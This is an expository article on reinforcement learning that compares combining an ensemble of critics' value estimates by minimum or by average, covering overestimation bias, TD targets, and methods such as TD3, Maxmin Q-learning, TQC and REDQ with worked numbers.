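# Combining an ensemble's value estimates by minimum or by average in reinforcement learning

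## Value targets, ensembles and what "conservative" means

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. Many agents train an ensemble, a set of neural networks that all predict the same thing, typically how much reward an action will eventually bring. The networks rarely agree exactly, so the agent needs an aggregation rule, a function that combines their predictions into one number it can learn from. Taking the minimum penalizes every action on which the networks disagree, while taking the average does not, which leaves the agent freer to try those actions but more exposed to mistakes in the predictions.

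### Returns, Q-values and the TD target

At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment (for a walking robot, the angles and speeds of its joints), takes an action, and receives the next state and a reward, which is a single number. Its policy is the rule that maps states to actions. The agent tries to maximize the return, which is the sum of all rewards from now on, each multiplied by a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) once for every step of delay. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives the example of γ = 0.99, for which a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. Discounting keeps the sum finite and gives the agent a slight incentive to reach rewards sooner.

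The Q-value of an action in a state is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action and follows its policy from then on. If the agent knew the exact Q-values, it could easily improve its policy by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state. In practice it has to estimate them, and in any problem too large for a lookup table it does so with a neural network called the critic.

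One way to train a critic is to play many episodes to the end and average the returns. Murphy points out that this gives very noisy estimates, because each return adds up many random rewards, and that the agent cannot update anything until the episode is over. Temporal-difference (TD) learning waits for only one step. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and landing in state s′, the agent computes the TD target

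y = r + γ Q(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action its policy would take next, and adjusts the critic so that Q(s, a) moves towards y. The r in this formula is an observation. The rest is the critic's own prediction, and the name for learning from one's own predictions is bootstrapping.

Murphy gives a small example in which the effect of a reward spreads backwards one cell per episode. Three cells lie in a row, the agent earns a reward of 1 for leaving at the far end and nothing otherwise, γ is 0.9, and all Q-values start at zero. In the first episode the agent leaves at the far end by chance, so the value of moving forward in the last cell becomes 1. In the second episode the value of moving forward in the middle cell becomes 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and in the third the value for the first cell becomes 0.81.

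Errors spread backward in the same way. If the last cell's value had mistakenly been 1.5, the middle cell would have learned 1.35 and the first cell about 1.2, even though the agent never saw a wrong reward. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) shows more generally that if every update leaves a small residual error, the critic ends up predicting the return minus the discounted sum of all future residuals. *Averaged-DQN* (Anschel, Baram and Shimkin, 2016) calculates how random errors build up along a chain of states when they are independent and average to zero. The variance of the estimate at the start is the sum of the error variances of all the states on the chain, each multiplied by γ² for every step from the start. For γ = 0.99 and a hundred equally noisy states, that is about 43 times the variance of a single error.

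Besides being noisy, an agent's value estimates may diverge when it bootstraps, uses an approximator such as a neural network, and learns from data that another policy collected. Murphy reproduces a classic seven-state example in which every reward is zero and the correct value is zero everywhere, yet the parameters grow without limit.

### Why the highest prediction is usually too high

Even if a critic's errors average to zero, an agent that chooses the action with the highest estimate will tend to overestimate that action's value. Suppose ten actions are all truly worth 0, and the critic's estimate for each is off by a random amount between −1 and 1. The highest of the ten estimates will almost always be positive, and it averages about 0.82 by a formula in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015). Each estimate is unbiased on its own, but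 choosing the highest tends to select an action whose error is positive, much as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overrated the goods.

Q-learning makes this choice at every update because its TD target uses the highest predicted value in the next state. *Double Q-learning* (Van Hasselt, 2010) used a game of roulette to show how large the resulting overestimation can be. The agent could place any of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose about five cents on average, or stop playing, which pays $0. After 100,000 rounds in which it updated every action, Q-learning valued each bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. With a better schedule of learning rates, it still valued every bet above $9.50. All the bets lead back to the same state, so any overestimate in the maximum carried over into the next round of targets.

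The upward bias arises largely regardless of where the errors come from. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver found it even in environments without randomness, when they fitted curves to a limited number of exact values. In 2015 they also compared the predictions of DQN, a Q-learning agent built on a deep network, with the returns its trained policy collected on six Atari games. The predictions ended up consistently higher than the returns, and in two games where the gap was extreme, the agent's scores dropped as the overestimation began.

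The overestimation hurt the scores because it was uneven. Adding the same constant to every value would have left the ranking of actions unchanged. Anschel and colleagues expect the bias to be largest in states where the actions have similar values and in states at the start of a long trajectory. The bias also differs from the deliberate optimism that some agents use for exploration. An exploration bonus goes to actions the agent has hardly tried and fades as it tries them, whereas the roulette bets were still overvalued after 100,000 updates.

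Robot actions are usually continuous quantities, such as joint torques, so there is no practical way to compare them all. Actor-critic methods therefore train another network, the actor, to output an action directly, and adjust it in whatever direction raises the critic's prediction. Although this involves no explicit maximum, it still favours actions that the critic overvalues. Fujimoto and colleagues prove this by comparing two small updates to the same actor, a real one that follows the critic and an ideal one that follows the true Q-values. The real update does at least as well by the critic's prediction, and the ideal update does at least as well in actual returns. So unless the critic undervalues the ideal update, it must overvalue the real one. The bias from one such step may be tiny, but it can grow because the actor moves towards bad actions with high predictions, and the next targets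 are based on the values of those actions. On two simulated walking tasks in 2018, the predictions of DDPG, then a standard actor-critic method, rose clearly above the returns its policy obtained.

### Three remedies, from 2010 to 2018

In 2010, van Hasselt proposed keeping two sets of value estimates, learned from separate experiences. One set picks the best action and the other supplies its value. If chance makes an action look too good in one set, the other set doesn't share that error, so the overestimation is removed. The method tends to underestimate instead, because when the first set picks an inferior action, the second supplies that action's value without inflating it. This underestimation was insignificant in the roulette game. The 2015 work on Atari applied the idea to deep networks.

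In 2016, Anschel and colleagues used averaging to reduce the noise in the value estimates. They still took the highest value to compute the target, but they first averaged the estimates from the last several versions of the network. They also analysed the mean of K separately trained networks, which divides the variance of the errors by K if those errors are uncorrelated. With less noise, taking the maximum causes less overestimation, though the remaining bias is still upward.

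Fujimoto and colleagues found in 2018 that the deep-network version of van Hasselt's idea did little to reduce overestimation in actor-critic agents. It uses an older copy of the critic to provide an independent estimate, but the actor changes so slowly that the copy and the original are nearly the same. Training two critics side by side worked better but still produced overestimates. They therefore built the target from the smaller of the two predictions, which is called clipped double Q-learning (a later section gives the algorithm). They accepted that this target may be too low, arguing that an actor avoids actions with low predictions, so underestimates do not spread through the policy as overestimates do. However, an agent that avoids an action also collects no data that could correct its value.

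None of these remedies has replaced the others. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) extended the minimum to larger ensembles. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) returned to van Hasselt's separation of choosing an action from valuing it, noting that the 2015 adaptation had only partly removed the bias.

### What disagreement can and cannot reveal

The spread of an ensemble's value estimates can give some indication of how wrong its critics might be. Each critic starts from different random weights, and some designs also vary the data. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026), for example, has each of its five critics skip a random fifth of the samples. Training pulls the critics to similar values where data are plentiful. Where data are scarce, their estimates tend to differ more, because each depends largely on the critic's initial weights and how it happens to generalise.

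*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) makes this exact for a linear predictor with more parameters than data points. Training changes only the combinations of weights that the data constrain, and the rest keep their random starting values. The members therefore disagree about an input to the extent that it depends on the unconstrained combinations. They disagree about the right inputs, but the ensemble's variance is (α/τ)² times the correct Bayesian variance, where α is the spread of the starting weights and τ is the spread of the weights considered plausible before seeing the data. Doubling α quadruples the ensemble's variance even though the data have not changed. If this carries over even roughly to deep critics, a designer who subtracts a multiple of the ensemble's spread from its mean cannot expect one multiple to suit every network.

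Measurements on real networks give mixed evidence that ensemble disagreement tracks error. *Adaptive Ensemble Aggregation for Actor-Critics* (2025) reports that disagreement between critics is high early in training, when data are limited, and generally falls later, but critics that agree are not necessarily right. For one family of learned models of the environment, *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.678 between disagreement and error in situations that a policy trained for the task would reach, but only 0.027 under random actions. The exact figures should not carry much weight, since they come from a single family with five training seeds. Still, disagreement did not track error away from familiar behaviour, where a cautious agent would most need it to. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian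 and Beta Policies* (2026) reports a related failure in imitation learning, where the agent was penalised whenever an ensemble's variance rose above the level seen on expert data. With one type of policy, the variance often stayed below that level, so the agent received a nearly constant reward and could learn very little from it.

Researchers can also easily validate critic disagreement against the wrong measure. On 18 simulated control tasks, *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the early gap between two critics in one run predicts how far critics from separate runs will differ (R² = 0.77). This supports using the gap to forecast whether a result will repeat, but it doesn't show that a small gap means accurate critics, because critics in every run could share the same mistake.

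The usual training set-up encourages critics to share mistakes. Fujimoto and colleagues observed that their two critics were not independent, because both learned from the same stored experience and each helped to form the other's targets. If every critic trains towards a target that is too high, all of them learn the error and their disagreement does not reveal it. Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *CARE-VI* that the gap between two critics measures how their errors differ and cannot represent a fluctuation common to both. Their method therefore adds a fixed minimum amount of uncertainty even where the critics coincide. Disagreement also fails to measure randomness in the outcomes themselves. After enough spins, a set of critics could agree perfectly on the average payout of a roulette bet without being able to predict the next one.

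### Three meanings of "conservative"

Researchers call a value estimate conservative when it is deliberately low, as the minimum of several predictions is. They also call a policy conservative when it stays near actions that its data cover well. In work on safety, a conservative policy is one that causes few violations, such as collisions. Papers switch between these meanings, which causes a lot of confusion about the minimum.

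Low value estimates do not by themselves keep the agent near familiar actions, because lowering every value equally does not change which action it chooses. The minimum affects the choice by lowering some values more than others, and it favours familiar actions only to the extent that the critics disagree more about unfamiliar ones. A more direct way to stay close to the data is to penalise departures from the policy that collected it. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) calls algorithms that do this "proximal" and compares them with "uncertainty-aware" ones, which lower values according to how uncertain they are. Its theory and experiments both favoured the uncertainty-aware kind, and it warned that proximal algorithms may miss the best policy even with unlimited data.

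There is much less reason to expect low estimates to lead to few violations. Fujimoto and colleagues wrote that the minimum leads to "safer policy updates", because it favours states whose value estimates vary little. Their only objective was return, and "safer" there describes steadier learning. Suppose a delivery robot earns reward for speed and has crossed a busy courtyard thousands of times. Its two critics both estimate the value of that route at 10. For a side street it has barely tried, their estimates are 14 and 8. If the robot uses the average, it takes the side street, at 11 against 10. If it uses the minimum, it takes the courtyard, at 10 against 8. If it sometimes hits people in the courtyard and the reward does not count collisions, using the minimum leads it to take the more dangerous route.

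Hou and colleagues, who work on safety, write that agreement or disagreement within the ensemble does not establish whether an action is safe, and that their penalty on disagreement does not guarantee safety. They define safety through a separate cost with its own limit, and train separate critics to predict that cost. The cautious estimate of cost is the high one, so using the minimum for cost as well as reward would make the agent less careful.

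## What the minimum and the average do to a target

The delivery robot's two critics valued the side street at 14 and 8. Their average is 11 and each prediction lies 3 away from it, so the minimum equals the average less half the gap between the critics. The same holds for any two predictions:

min(Q₁, Q₂) = (Q₁ + Q₂)/2 − |Q₁ − Q₂|/2.

When an agent with two value estimates switches from the minimum to the average, the only change to its target is that half the gap between them is no longer subtracted from the average. The agent could also subtract a quarter of the gap, or add something to the average, and many papers describe this whole range with a single number.

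### One rule, several values of β

In the formula "mean minus β times standard deviation", β is the pessimism coefficient. A β of zero gives the average, a positive value makes the agent cautious, and a negative one makes it optimistic. The value that reproduces the minimum of two critics depends on how a paper computes the standard deviation, so published values of β are not directly comparable.

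*Better Exploration with Optimistic Actor-Critic* (Ciosek, Vuong and colleagues, 2019) uses the population formula for the standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of critics. For two critics, this gives half the gap (3 for the side street), so the minimum corresponds to β = 1. The sample formula divides by the number of critics minus one. This gives the gap divided by √2 (4.24 for the side street), so the minimum corresponds to β = 1/√2, about 0.71. *Exploring Pessimism and Optimism Dynamics in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Tasdighi, Werge and colleagues, 2024) uses the sample formula to describe TOP, a method by Moskovitz and colleagues that switches between two levels of pessimism during training. Both papers add the standard deviation term instead of subtracting it, so the values appear in print as −1 and −0.71. *Learning Pessimism for Reinforcement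 Learning* (Cetin and Celiktutan, 2023) replaces the standard deviation with the average gap between pairs of critics, so the minimum corresponds to a coefficient of 0.5.

This is easy to get wrong when copying a setting from one codebase to another. The more cautious of TOP's two settings is β = 1 under the sample formula, which values the side street at 11 − 4.24 = 6.76, below both critics' predictions. A designer who mistakes this setting for the ordinary minimum gets a penalty 41% larger than intended.

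With three or more critics, the standard deviation no longer determines how far the minimum falls below the mean. The predictions 10, 10 and 13 have the same mean and standard deviation as 9, 12 and 12, but the minimum is 1 below the mean in the first set and 2 below it in the second. This is because the minimum depends only on the lowest prediction, while the standard deviation depends on all of them. Subtracting a fixed multiple β of the standard deviation from the mean therefore reproduces the minimum only on average.

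### What more critics change

Suppose N critics predict the value of one fixed action, and their errors are independent and normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ. The table gives each rule's average error and how much its result would vary from one training of the ensemble to the next.

| Critics | Minimum: average error | Mean: average error | Minimum: standard deviation | Mean: standard deviation |
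|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00σ | 1.00σ |
| 2 | −0.56σ | 0 | 0.83σ | 0.71σ |
| 5 | −1.16σ | 0 | 0.67σ | 0.45σ |
| 10 | −1.54σ | 0 | 0.59σ | 0.32σ |

The variance of the mean of N estimates falls as 1/N. The minimum also varies less as N grows, but it settles around a value that is too low.

In *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble*, An, Moon and colleagues (2021) use an approximate formula that gives −0.60σ, −1.19σ and −1.56σ, close to these figures. They conclude that taking the minimum of N critics is similar to subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation from their mean, with the multiple growing as N grows. When they trained ten critics on a fixed dataset from a simulated running robot, the gap between the mean and the minimum closely followed the standard deviation of the predictions.

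The multiple of σ that the minimum deducts grows slowly with the number of critics. One task needed 500 critics, and by the same arithmetic the minimum of 500 deducts about 3σ, twice as much as the minimum of ten. The number of critics is also a coarse control at the low end, because the deduction jumps from zero with one critic to 0.56σ with two. A designer can get intermediate amounts by setting β directly or by taking the minimum over a random subset of the critics, a method the next section covers.

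Even when a designer sets β directly, caution still depends somewhat on ensemble size, because a standard deviation computed from a few critics tends to be too small. Under the population formula, β = 1 deducts 0.56σ on average with two critics, 0.84σ with five and 0.92σ with ten. Cetin and Celiktutan avoid this by measuring disagreement by the average gap between pairs of critics, which has the same expected size for any number of critics. A designer can then add critics to get a steadier estimate of the disagreement without making the agent more cautious.

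### What happens once the agent picks the best action

A Q-learning target uses the action with the highest estimate, and choosing that action favours positive errors. The mean looks better than the minimum for a fixed action, but comparing them in a Q-learning target depends on how much of this upward bias each removes.

*Maxmin Q-learning* answers it exactly for a simplified case. The algorithm keeps N estimates of every action's value, takes the lowest of the N for each action, and builds the target from the action whose lowest estimate is highest. Its Theorem 1 assumes that all M actions in the next state are truly worth the same, and that every estimate has an independent error, equally likely to fall anywhere between −τ and τ. The expected bias of the target is then

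γτ(1 − 2t), where t = M/(M + 1/N) × (M − 1)/(M − 1 + 1/N) × … × 1/(1 + 1/N).

With two equally good actions and one critic, t = 2/3 × 1/2 = 0.33, and the target is too high by 0.33γτ on average. With two critics and the minimum, t = 2/2.5 × 1/1.5 = 0.53, and the target is too low by 0.07γτ on average. The theorem does not cover averaging, but under the same assumptions the average of two critics gives a target that is too high by 0.23γτ. Averaging makes large errors rarer, but the higher of two averaged estimates still tends to be the one with the more positive error. This bias falls roughly as the inverse square root of the number of critics, so halving it takes about four times as many critics, and no finite number removes it.

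The minimum of two critics is almost unbiased in this example only because exactly two actions are tied. With ten tied actions, the formula gives a bias of +0.46γτ for the minimum of two critics, and it takes four critics to bring the bias almost exactly to zero. If one action is so much better than the rest that errors never change which action ranks first, choosing the best action adds no bias. A single critic and the average are then both correct on average, while the minimum of two is too low by 0.33γτ. One task can contain all of these states, so any fixed N overestimates in some of them and underestimates in others. Continuous actions have no count M, so a designer cannot use the theorem to choose the number of critics.

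The bias has proved hard to predict. Cetin and Celiktutan measured it over ten runs of two simple actor-critic variants and found that it varied across tasks, stages of training and even runs that differed only in their random seed.

The theorem also treats τ as fixed, although it may depend on N. If the N estimators split a fixed number of samples, each learns from fewer, and τ grows with the square root of N. *Maxmin Q-learning* calculates that N must then be at least 8 for the minimum to have a lower variance than one estimator trained on all the samples. Averaging has no advantage over that single estimator, because the means of N equal shares of the samples average to the mean of all the samples. Averaging does help when the errors come from training itself, for example from random starting weights or random batches, and deep networks have many such errors.

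### A problem in which either bias can help

An unbiased target is not always the one that makes an agent learn fastest. *Maxmin Q-learning* shows this with a problem of two states. The agent starts in state A, where going right ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left leads to state B, which offers eight actions. Each of them ends the episode with a reward of μ plus random noise between −1 and 1. If μ is positive, the agent should go left, and if μ is negative, it should go right. (The paper's figure uses μ = 0.1 and μ = −0.1, though its text speaks of 1 and −1.)

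The eight actions in B are tied, as the theorem assumes, and the experiment used no discounting. If the errors were also uniform, the value of B would be too high by 0.78τ with one estimate and by 0.40τ with the minimum of two. It would be too low by 0.06τ with the minimum of four, 0.30τ with the minimum of six and 0.44τ with the minimum of eight. The agent goes left if it overrates B and right if it underrates B, whatever the sign of μ.

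Over 5,000 runs, ordinary Q-learning found the best policy fastest when μ was positive. Maxmin moved towards that policy for every N from 2 to 8, but double Q-learning, which tends to underestimate, settled on a worse one. When μ was negative, every method found the best policy and the order reversed, with double Q-learning fastest, followed by Maxmin with the larger values of N.

Overestimates are easier to correct than underestimates. An agent that overrates B keeps going there and collects rewards that correct its estimate, while one that underrates B goes there only when it acts at random, which in this experiment was one episode in twenty. But overestimation sent the agent towards the noisy part of the problem, and whether that helped depended only on whether that part happened to be worth visiting, so the experiment does not show that overestimation is a good way to explore.

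### How a small deduction grows

All of these biases are for a single target, and bootstrapping compounds them.

Suppose that every target deducts d from the value of the next state, in a task that never ends. The agent trains Q(s, a) towards r + γ(Q(s′, a′) − d). Starting from correct values, the first round of updates lowers every value by γd. The next round builds its targets from the lowered values, so the total becomes γd + γ²d, and it goes on growing towards

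γd + γ²d + γ³d + … = γd/(1 − γ).

With d = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the total reduction in value is 0.099/0.01 = 9.9. An agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step has a true value of 100, so a deduction worth a tenth of one step's reward removes about a tenth of the total. At γ = 0.9, the same deduction would lower the value by only 0.9. If every state offered two tied actions under the assumptions of Theorem 1, the values at γ = 0.99 would be too high by 33τ with one critic and 23τ with the average of two, and too low by 6.6τ with the minimum.

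A constant deduction has the same effect as giving the agent γd less reward at every step. In an endless task, this leaves the ranking of actions unchanged. In a task with episodes, states near the end lose less value because fewer deductions remain. With ten deductions left, the value in the example falls by 0.95 instead of 9.9. The deduction therefore favours actions that end the episode sooner, which is a problem for a walking robot whose episode ends when it falls over.

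Underestimation spreads through the targets, although Fujimoto and colleagues preferred it to overestimation because, they argued, it does not spread through the policy. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which this can keep an agent from learning to take the better action indefinitely. In state 0, the agent can stay for a reward of 1.1 per step or move to state 1, where it earns 1 per step forever. With γ = 0.99, staying is worth 110 and moving is worth 100. Every update adds a random error between −1 and 1, which is small compared with the difference of 10.

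Suppose the agent currently values state 0 at about 100.16. Its target for staying is 1.1 + 0.99 × 100.16 = 100.26, and its target for moving is 100. These differ by only 0.26, so the errors make it pick moving 38% of the time. Double Q-learning values state 0 by the average outcome of these choices, 0.62 × 100.26 + 0.38 × 100, which is again 100.16. The low value keeps the two targets close, which leads to the mistakes that keep the value low. The correct value of 110 is also stable, so the value the agent settles on depends on its initial estimate.

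Ren and colleagues found that clipped double Q-learning, which uses the minimum, has several such fixed points in a slightly modified version of the problem. They could not settle whether ordinary Q-learning has them too. They compare the bad points to saddle points in optimization, which slow learning until random fluctuations eventually move it past them, so the example is better evidence of slow learning than of permanent failure.

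None of this happens if the errors disappear. *Maxmin Q-learning* proves that both the minimum and the average lead to the optimal values, given a lookup table, suitable learning rates and infinitely many updates of every action. Once all the estimates for an action agree, the two rules return the same number. *A Case for Validation Buffer in Pessimistic Actor-Critic* (2024) reports that deep critics keep disagreeing throughout training, and concludes that the usual guarantee of convergence to the policy's true values fails whenever β is not zero.

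### The case for averaging, and the evidence

Choosing the action with the highest estimated value leads to overestimation because the estimates are noisy. Averaging reduces the noise itself, while taking the minimum offsets the resulting overestimation. If the errors are uncorrelated, averaging K separately trained networks divides the variance by K. Averaged-DQN, introduced by Anschel and colleagues, instead averages the last K saved copies of one network. In theory this reduces the variance even more, because each copy learned from targets that were themselves averages, so errors from later states are averaged several times as they propagate back to earlier ones. Averaged-DQN needs K predictions for each target but trains only one network.

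In 2016, Anschel and colleagues tested averaging on three Atari games, with seven runs for each setting. In Asterix, where ordinary DQN collapsed to an average score of 196, averaging five copies gave 6,960 and averaging fifteen gave 8,365. In Seaquest, the score rose from 3,775 with DQN to 10,475 with fifteen copies. In Breakout, it rose from 245 to 382 with five copies and then stayed level, while the standard deviation between runs fell from about 125 to 20. The predicted values fell as the number of copies increased, consistent with the theory.

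The assumption of uncorrelated errors is doubtful here, because each copy starts from the weights of the one before and the agent replaces only 1% of its stored experience between copies. The formula therefore probably overstates how much noise averaging removes, even though the scores improved.

*Reducing Variance in Temporal-Difference Value Estimation via Ensemble of Deep Networks* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduces MeanQ, an algorithm that does more to make the networks' errors less correlated. MeanQ trains five networks towards targets built from the average of all five. The networks share one store of experience, but each draws its own random batches from it. Using separate batches takes more computation, because all five networks must make predictions for each batch, which means 25 sets of predictions per round instead of five. The averaged target was steady enough that the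 agent didn't need a target network, the slowly updated copy of the critic that most deep agents use to stabilize their targets.

On 26 Atari games after 100,000 steps, MeanQ beat SUNRISE, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, in 16 games and by 68% on average. After 500,000 steps, it beat Rainbow DQN, a widely used combination of improvements to DQN, in 21 games and by 49% on average. Drawing a separate batch for each network mattered a great deal. When all five networks learned from the same batches, averaging them did only modestly better than averaging saved copies of one network. Anschel and colleagues had found the opposite in a small grid world, where copies of one network overestimated less than separate networks did. But their networks could learn from every possible transition in the grid, so the Atari result is the better guide for a designer with limited data.

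These experiments show that averaging improves on a single noisy network, but they say little about how it compares with the minimum. SUNRISE, for instance, trains each network towards its own prediction and gives less weight to uncertain targets. (A later section compares shared targets with independent ones.)

*Maxmin Q-learning* compared the two rules in 2020 on seven small games, with 20 runs each. Both methods could use between two and nine networks, and the paper shows each at its best setting. The minimum matched or beat averaging in every game, though it learned more slowly at first in the three games where its final scores were clearly higher. It also coped better with noisy rewards. In Mountain Car, where a car must get out of a valley in as few steps as possible, averaging failed to reach the goal within 5,000 steps when rewards were very noisy, while the minimum remained much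 more stable. But the comparison used the older form of averaging, two years before Liang and colleagues showed how much separate batches improve it. It also covered only problems with a short list of possible actions.

### When the critics share their errors

Nearly all of the arithmetic above assumes independent errors, but the errors of deep critics tend to be correlated. Liang and colleagues point out that no design can fully avoid this, because networks that benefit from a common average must influence each other's targets.

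Correlation between the critics' errors weakens the effect of both the average and the minimum. Suppose each error is the sum of a part shared by all N critics and a part of the critic's own, so that any two errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the mean is then σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/N), and the minimum's expected deduction is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ten critics and ρ = 0.8, averaging reduces the variance to 82% of a single critic's, compared with 10% if the errors were independent, and the minimum deducts 0.69σ instead of 1.54σ. Adding more critics cannot bring the variance of the mean below 80% of a single critic's. If two critics are identical, the minimum, the average and a single critic all give the same estimate, and with two tied actions all three overestimate by 0.33γτ.

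Critics trained on different data can still give similar estimates. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an attempt to train each member of an ensemble on a separate part of a fixed dataset. The members differed very little, so their spread understated the uncertainty and made the agent more prone to choose actions that the data did not cover.

An and colleagues traced part of this to the critics' slopes, meaning how quickly each critic's prediction changes as the action changes. Training makes the critics' predictions similar for actions in the data. If their slopes also match in some direction, the predictions stay similar as the action moves away from the data in that direction, even if they are wrong. Taking the minimum then barely lowers the estimates for those untried actions. On a simulated hopping robot, An and colleagues needed 500 critics to learn stably,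 and they found that policies became much worse when the critics' slopes were closely aligned. They then added a term to the training objective that pushes the slopes apart, and could match the larger ensembles with as little as a tenth of the critics.

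## Choosing a rule for an agent that gathers its own data

An agent that acts while it learns can correct some of its own errors, because it soon tries the actions it overrates. For these online agents, the minimum of two critics became the usual choice after 2018. *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (Nauman, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) still described it as a technique that most modern actor-critic algorithms use. But the paper's experiments gave evidence against using the minimum, and two later designs for robot control use the average instead. The older results in favour of the minimum came from small critics without normalisation, so the choice now depends largely on the kind of network used for the critic.

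### Clipped double Q-learning in TD3

TD3, the 2018 algorithm of Fujimoto and colleagues, introduced clipped double Q-learning. It trains one actor and two critics, and keeps a slowly changing copy of each of these three networks. After every step in the environment, it does the following:

1. It stores the transition it has just experienced, which came from the actor's chosen action plus a little random noise for exploration.
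2. It draws 100 stored transitions at random.
3. For each transition, the copy of the actor proposes an action in the next state, and the agent adds a small amount of noise to it. This keeps the target from depending on a narrow peak in the critics' predictions.
4. The copies of the two critics value that action, and the agent builds the target from the lower value: y = r + γ min(Q₁, Q₂).
5. Both critics take a training step towards the same y.
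6. On every second step, the actor changes in the direction that raises the first critic's prediction, and the three copies move 0.5% of the way towards the networks they follow.

Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, and the two critics estimate the next action's value at 50 and 47. The minimum gives a target of 47.5, the average gives 49.0, and the first critic alone gives 50.5.

Fujimoto and colleagues derived the minimum from van Hasselt's double Q-learning, in which each critic learns from the other's values. The two critics are not independent, so in some states the second's value is even higher than the first's, which already tends to be too high. They capped the second value at the first, which is the same as taking the minimum of the two. The target is therefore never higher than it would be with only the first critic, and it is lower when the second critic's value is lower.

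They then removed only the minimum from TD3. The table gives average returns at the end of training on four simulated robots, over ten runs of a million steps each. The last column gives the returns when van Hasselt's original scheme replaced the minimum.

| Task | TD3 with the minimum | TD3 without it | With double Q-learning instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 | 9,434 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 | 1,774 |
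| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 | 3,100 |
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 | 2,446 |

Using the minimum multiplied the return by almost five on Ant, a four-legged robot, and by about 1.8 on Hopper and Walker2d. It made no clear difference on HalfCheetah, where TD3's best returns varied by about 860 between runs. Its effect also depended on the rest of the algorithm. When Fujimoto and colleagues added only the minimum to their retuned version of DDPG, the return rose from 564 to 3,819 on Ant, barely changed on Hopper, and fell from 8,401 to 6,470 on HalfCheetah.

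TD3 without the minimum learns from a single critic's value, and none of these variants averaged the two critics. The ablation therefore shows that these agents needed some protection against overestimation on three of the four tasks, but not that the minimum works better than an average would.

### More critics under the minimum

In *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics*, Kuznetsov, Shvechikov and colleagues (2020) tested whether taking the minimum of more than two critics improves on the minimum of two. They used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a method that also rewards the actor for keeping its choices random. SAC uses the lower of two critics' predictions both to build the target and to train the actor, whereas TD3 trains its actor with only one critic.

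Kuznetsov and colleagues varied the number of critics over which SAC takes the minimum, with four runs per setting. They tried SAC's usual critics, which have two hidden layers of 256 units, and larger ones with three layers of 512. Changing the number of critics did not improve on SAC's published results with either size.

The paper that introduced truncated quantile critics (TQC) argues that the number of critics is too coarse a control on caution, and that taking the minimum wastes the ensemble by ignoring every prediction except the lowest. TQC sets the amount of caution separately from the number of critics. Each of five critics predicts 25 values that together describe the range of returns an action might bring. The agent pools all 125 values, drops the highest few and builds the target from the rest. Dropping two values per critic removes 10 of the 125, or 8%.

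The best number of values to drop differed between tasks: five per critic for Hopper, two for Walker2d, Ant and Humanoid, and none for HalfCheetah. Dropping none amounts to averaging the critics, so HalfCheetah did best without pessimism, in line with the TD3 ablation. With these settings, TQC achieved higher returns than SAC on all five tasks over ten runs, for example 9,540 against 7,760 on Humanoid. The comparison favours TQC somewhat, because it had larger critics and a setting chosen for each task. Truncation also penalizes variation in the returns themselves, as well as disagreement between critics. A high value in the pool may be one critic's mistake or a lucky outcome that sometimes occurs, and TQC drops it in either case.

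Adding critics improved TQC up to about three critics and made little difference after that. Extra critics don't change the fraction of values TQC drops, whereas under a minimum every extra critic lowers the target. This suggests that SAC gained nothing from larger ensembles because the added pessimism cancelled the benefit of better estimates. However, TQC with five critics was slower, taking 37 seconds to run a thousand steps of Humanoid, compared with 11 seconds for SAC.

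Kuznetsov and colleagues also recorded which critics the dropped values came from. With two critics, about 65% of the dropped values on a typical transition came from one critic and 35% from the other, but over all the data each critic contributed half. The two critics overestimated in different places, and picking the lower prediction can remove errors when that happens.

### Ten critics, two at a time

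The update-to-data ratio is the number of training updates an agent makes on its stored data per step of experience. SAC normally makes one. Raising the ratio can help the agent learn more from each step, but it also gives the critics more chances to learn from their own errors before new data can correct them.

*Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) introduces REDQ, an agent with ten critics that makes 20 critic updates per environment step. For each update, REDQ draws a batch of stored transitions, picks two of the critics at random, builds the target from the lower of their predictions, and trains all ten critics towards that target. After the 20 updates, it updates the actor once, using the average prediction of all ten critics.

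Taking the minimum over two critics at a time makes the target only as pessimistic as it would be with an ordinary pair. In the earlier example of two equally good actions, the minimum over all ten critics would make the target too low by 0.73γτ, compared with 0.07γτ for a random pair.

Chen and colleagues prove a more general version for a lookup table. They assume that every critic's errors average to zero, that all errors are independent, and that for each action they follow the same distribution in every critic. Let N be the number of critics and m the number the agent draws for each target. Then:

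- The average bias of the target depends on m but not on N.
- With m = 1, the bias is zero or positive.
- Raising m never increases the bias.
- If the errors have an upper limit, some value of m makes the bias negative.

The first point holds because any m critics have the same distribution of errors as any other m, so it doesn't matter how many the draw leaves out. The third holds because adding a prediction to a minimum can never raise it. Unlike the formula in *Maxmin Q-learning*, the theorem doesn't require uniform errors or equally good actions.

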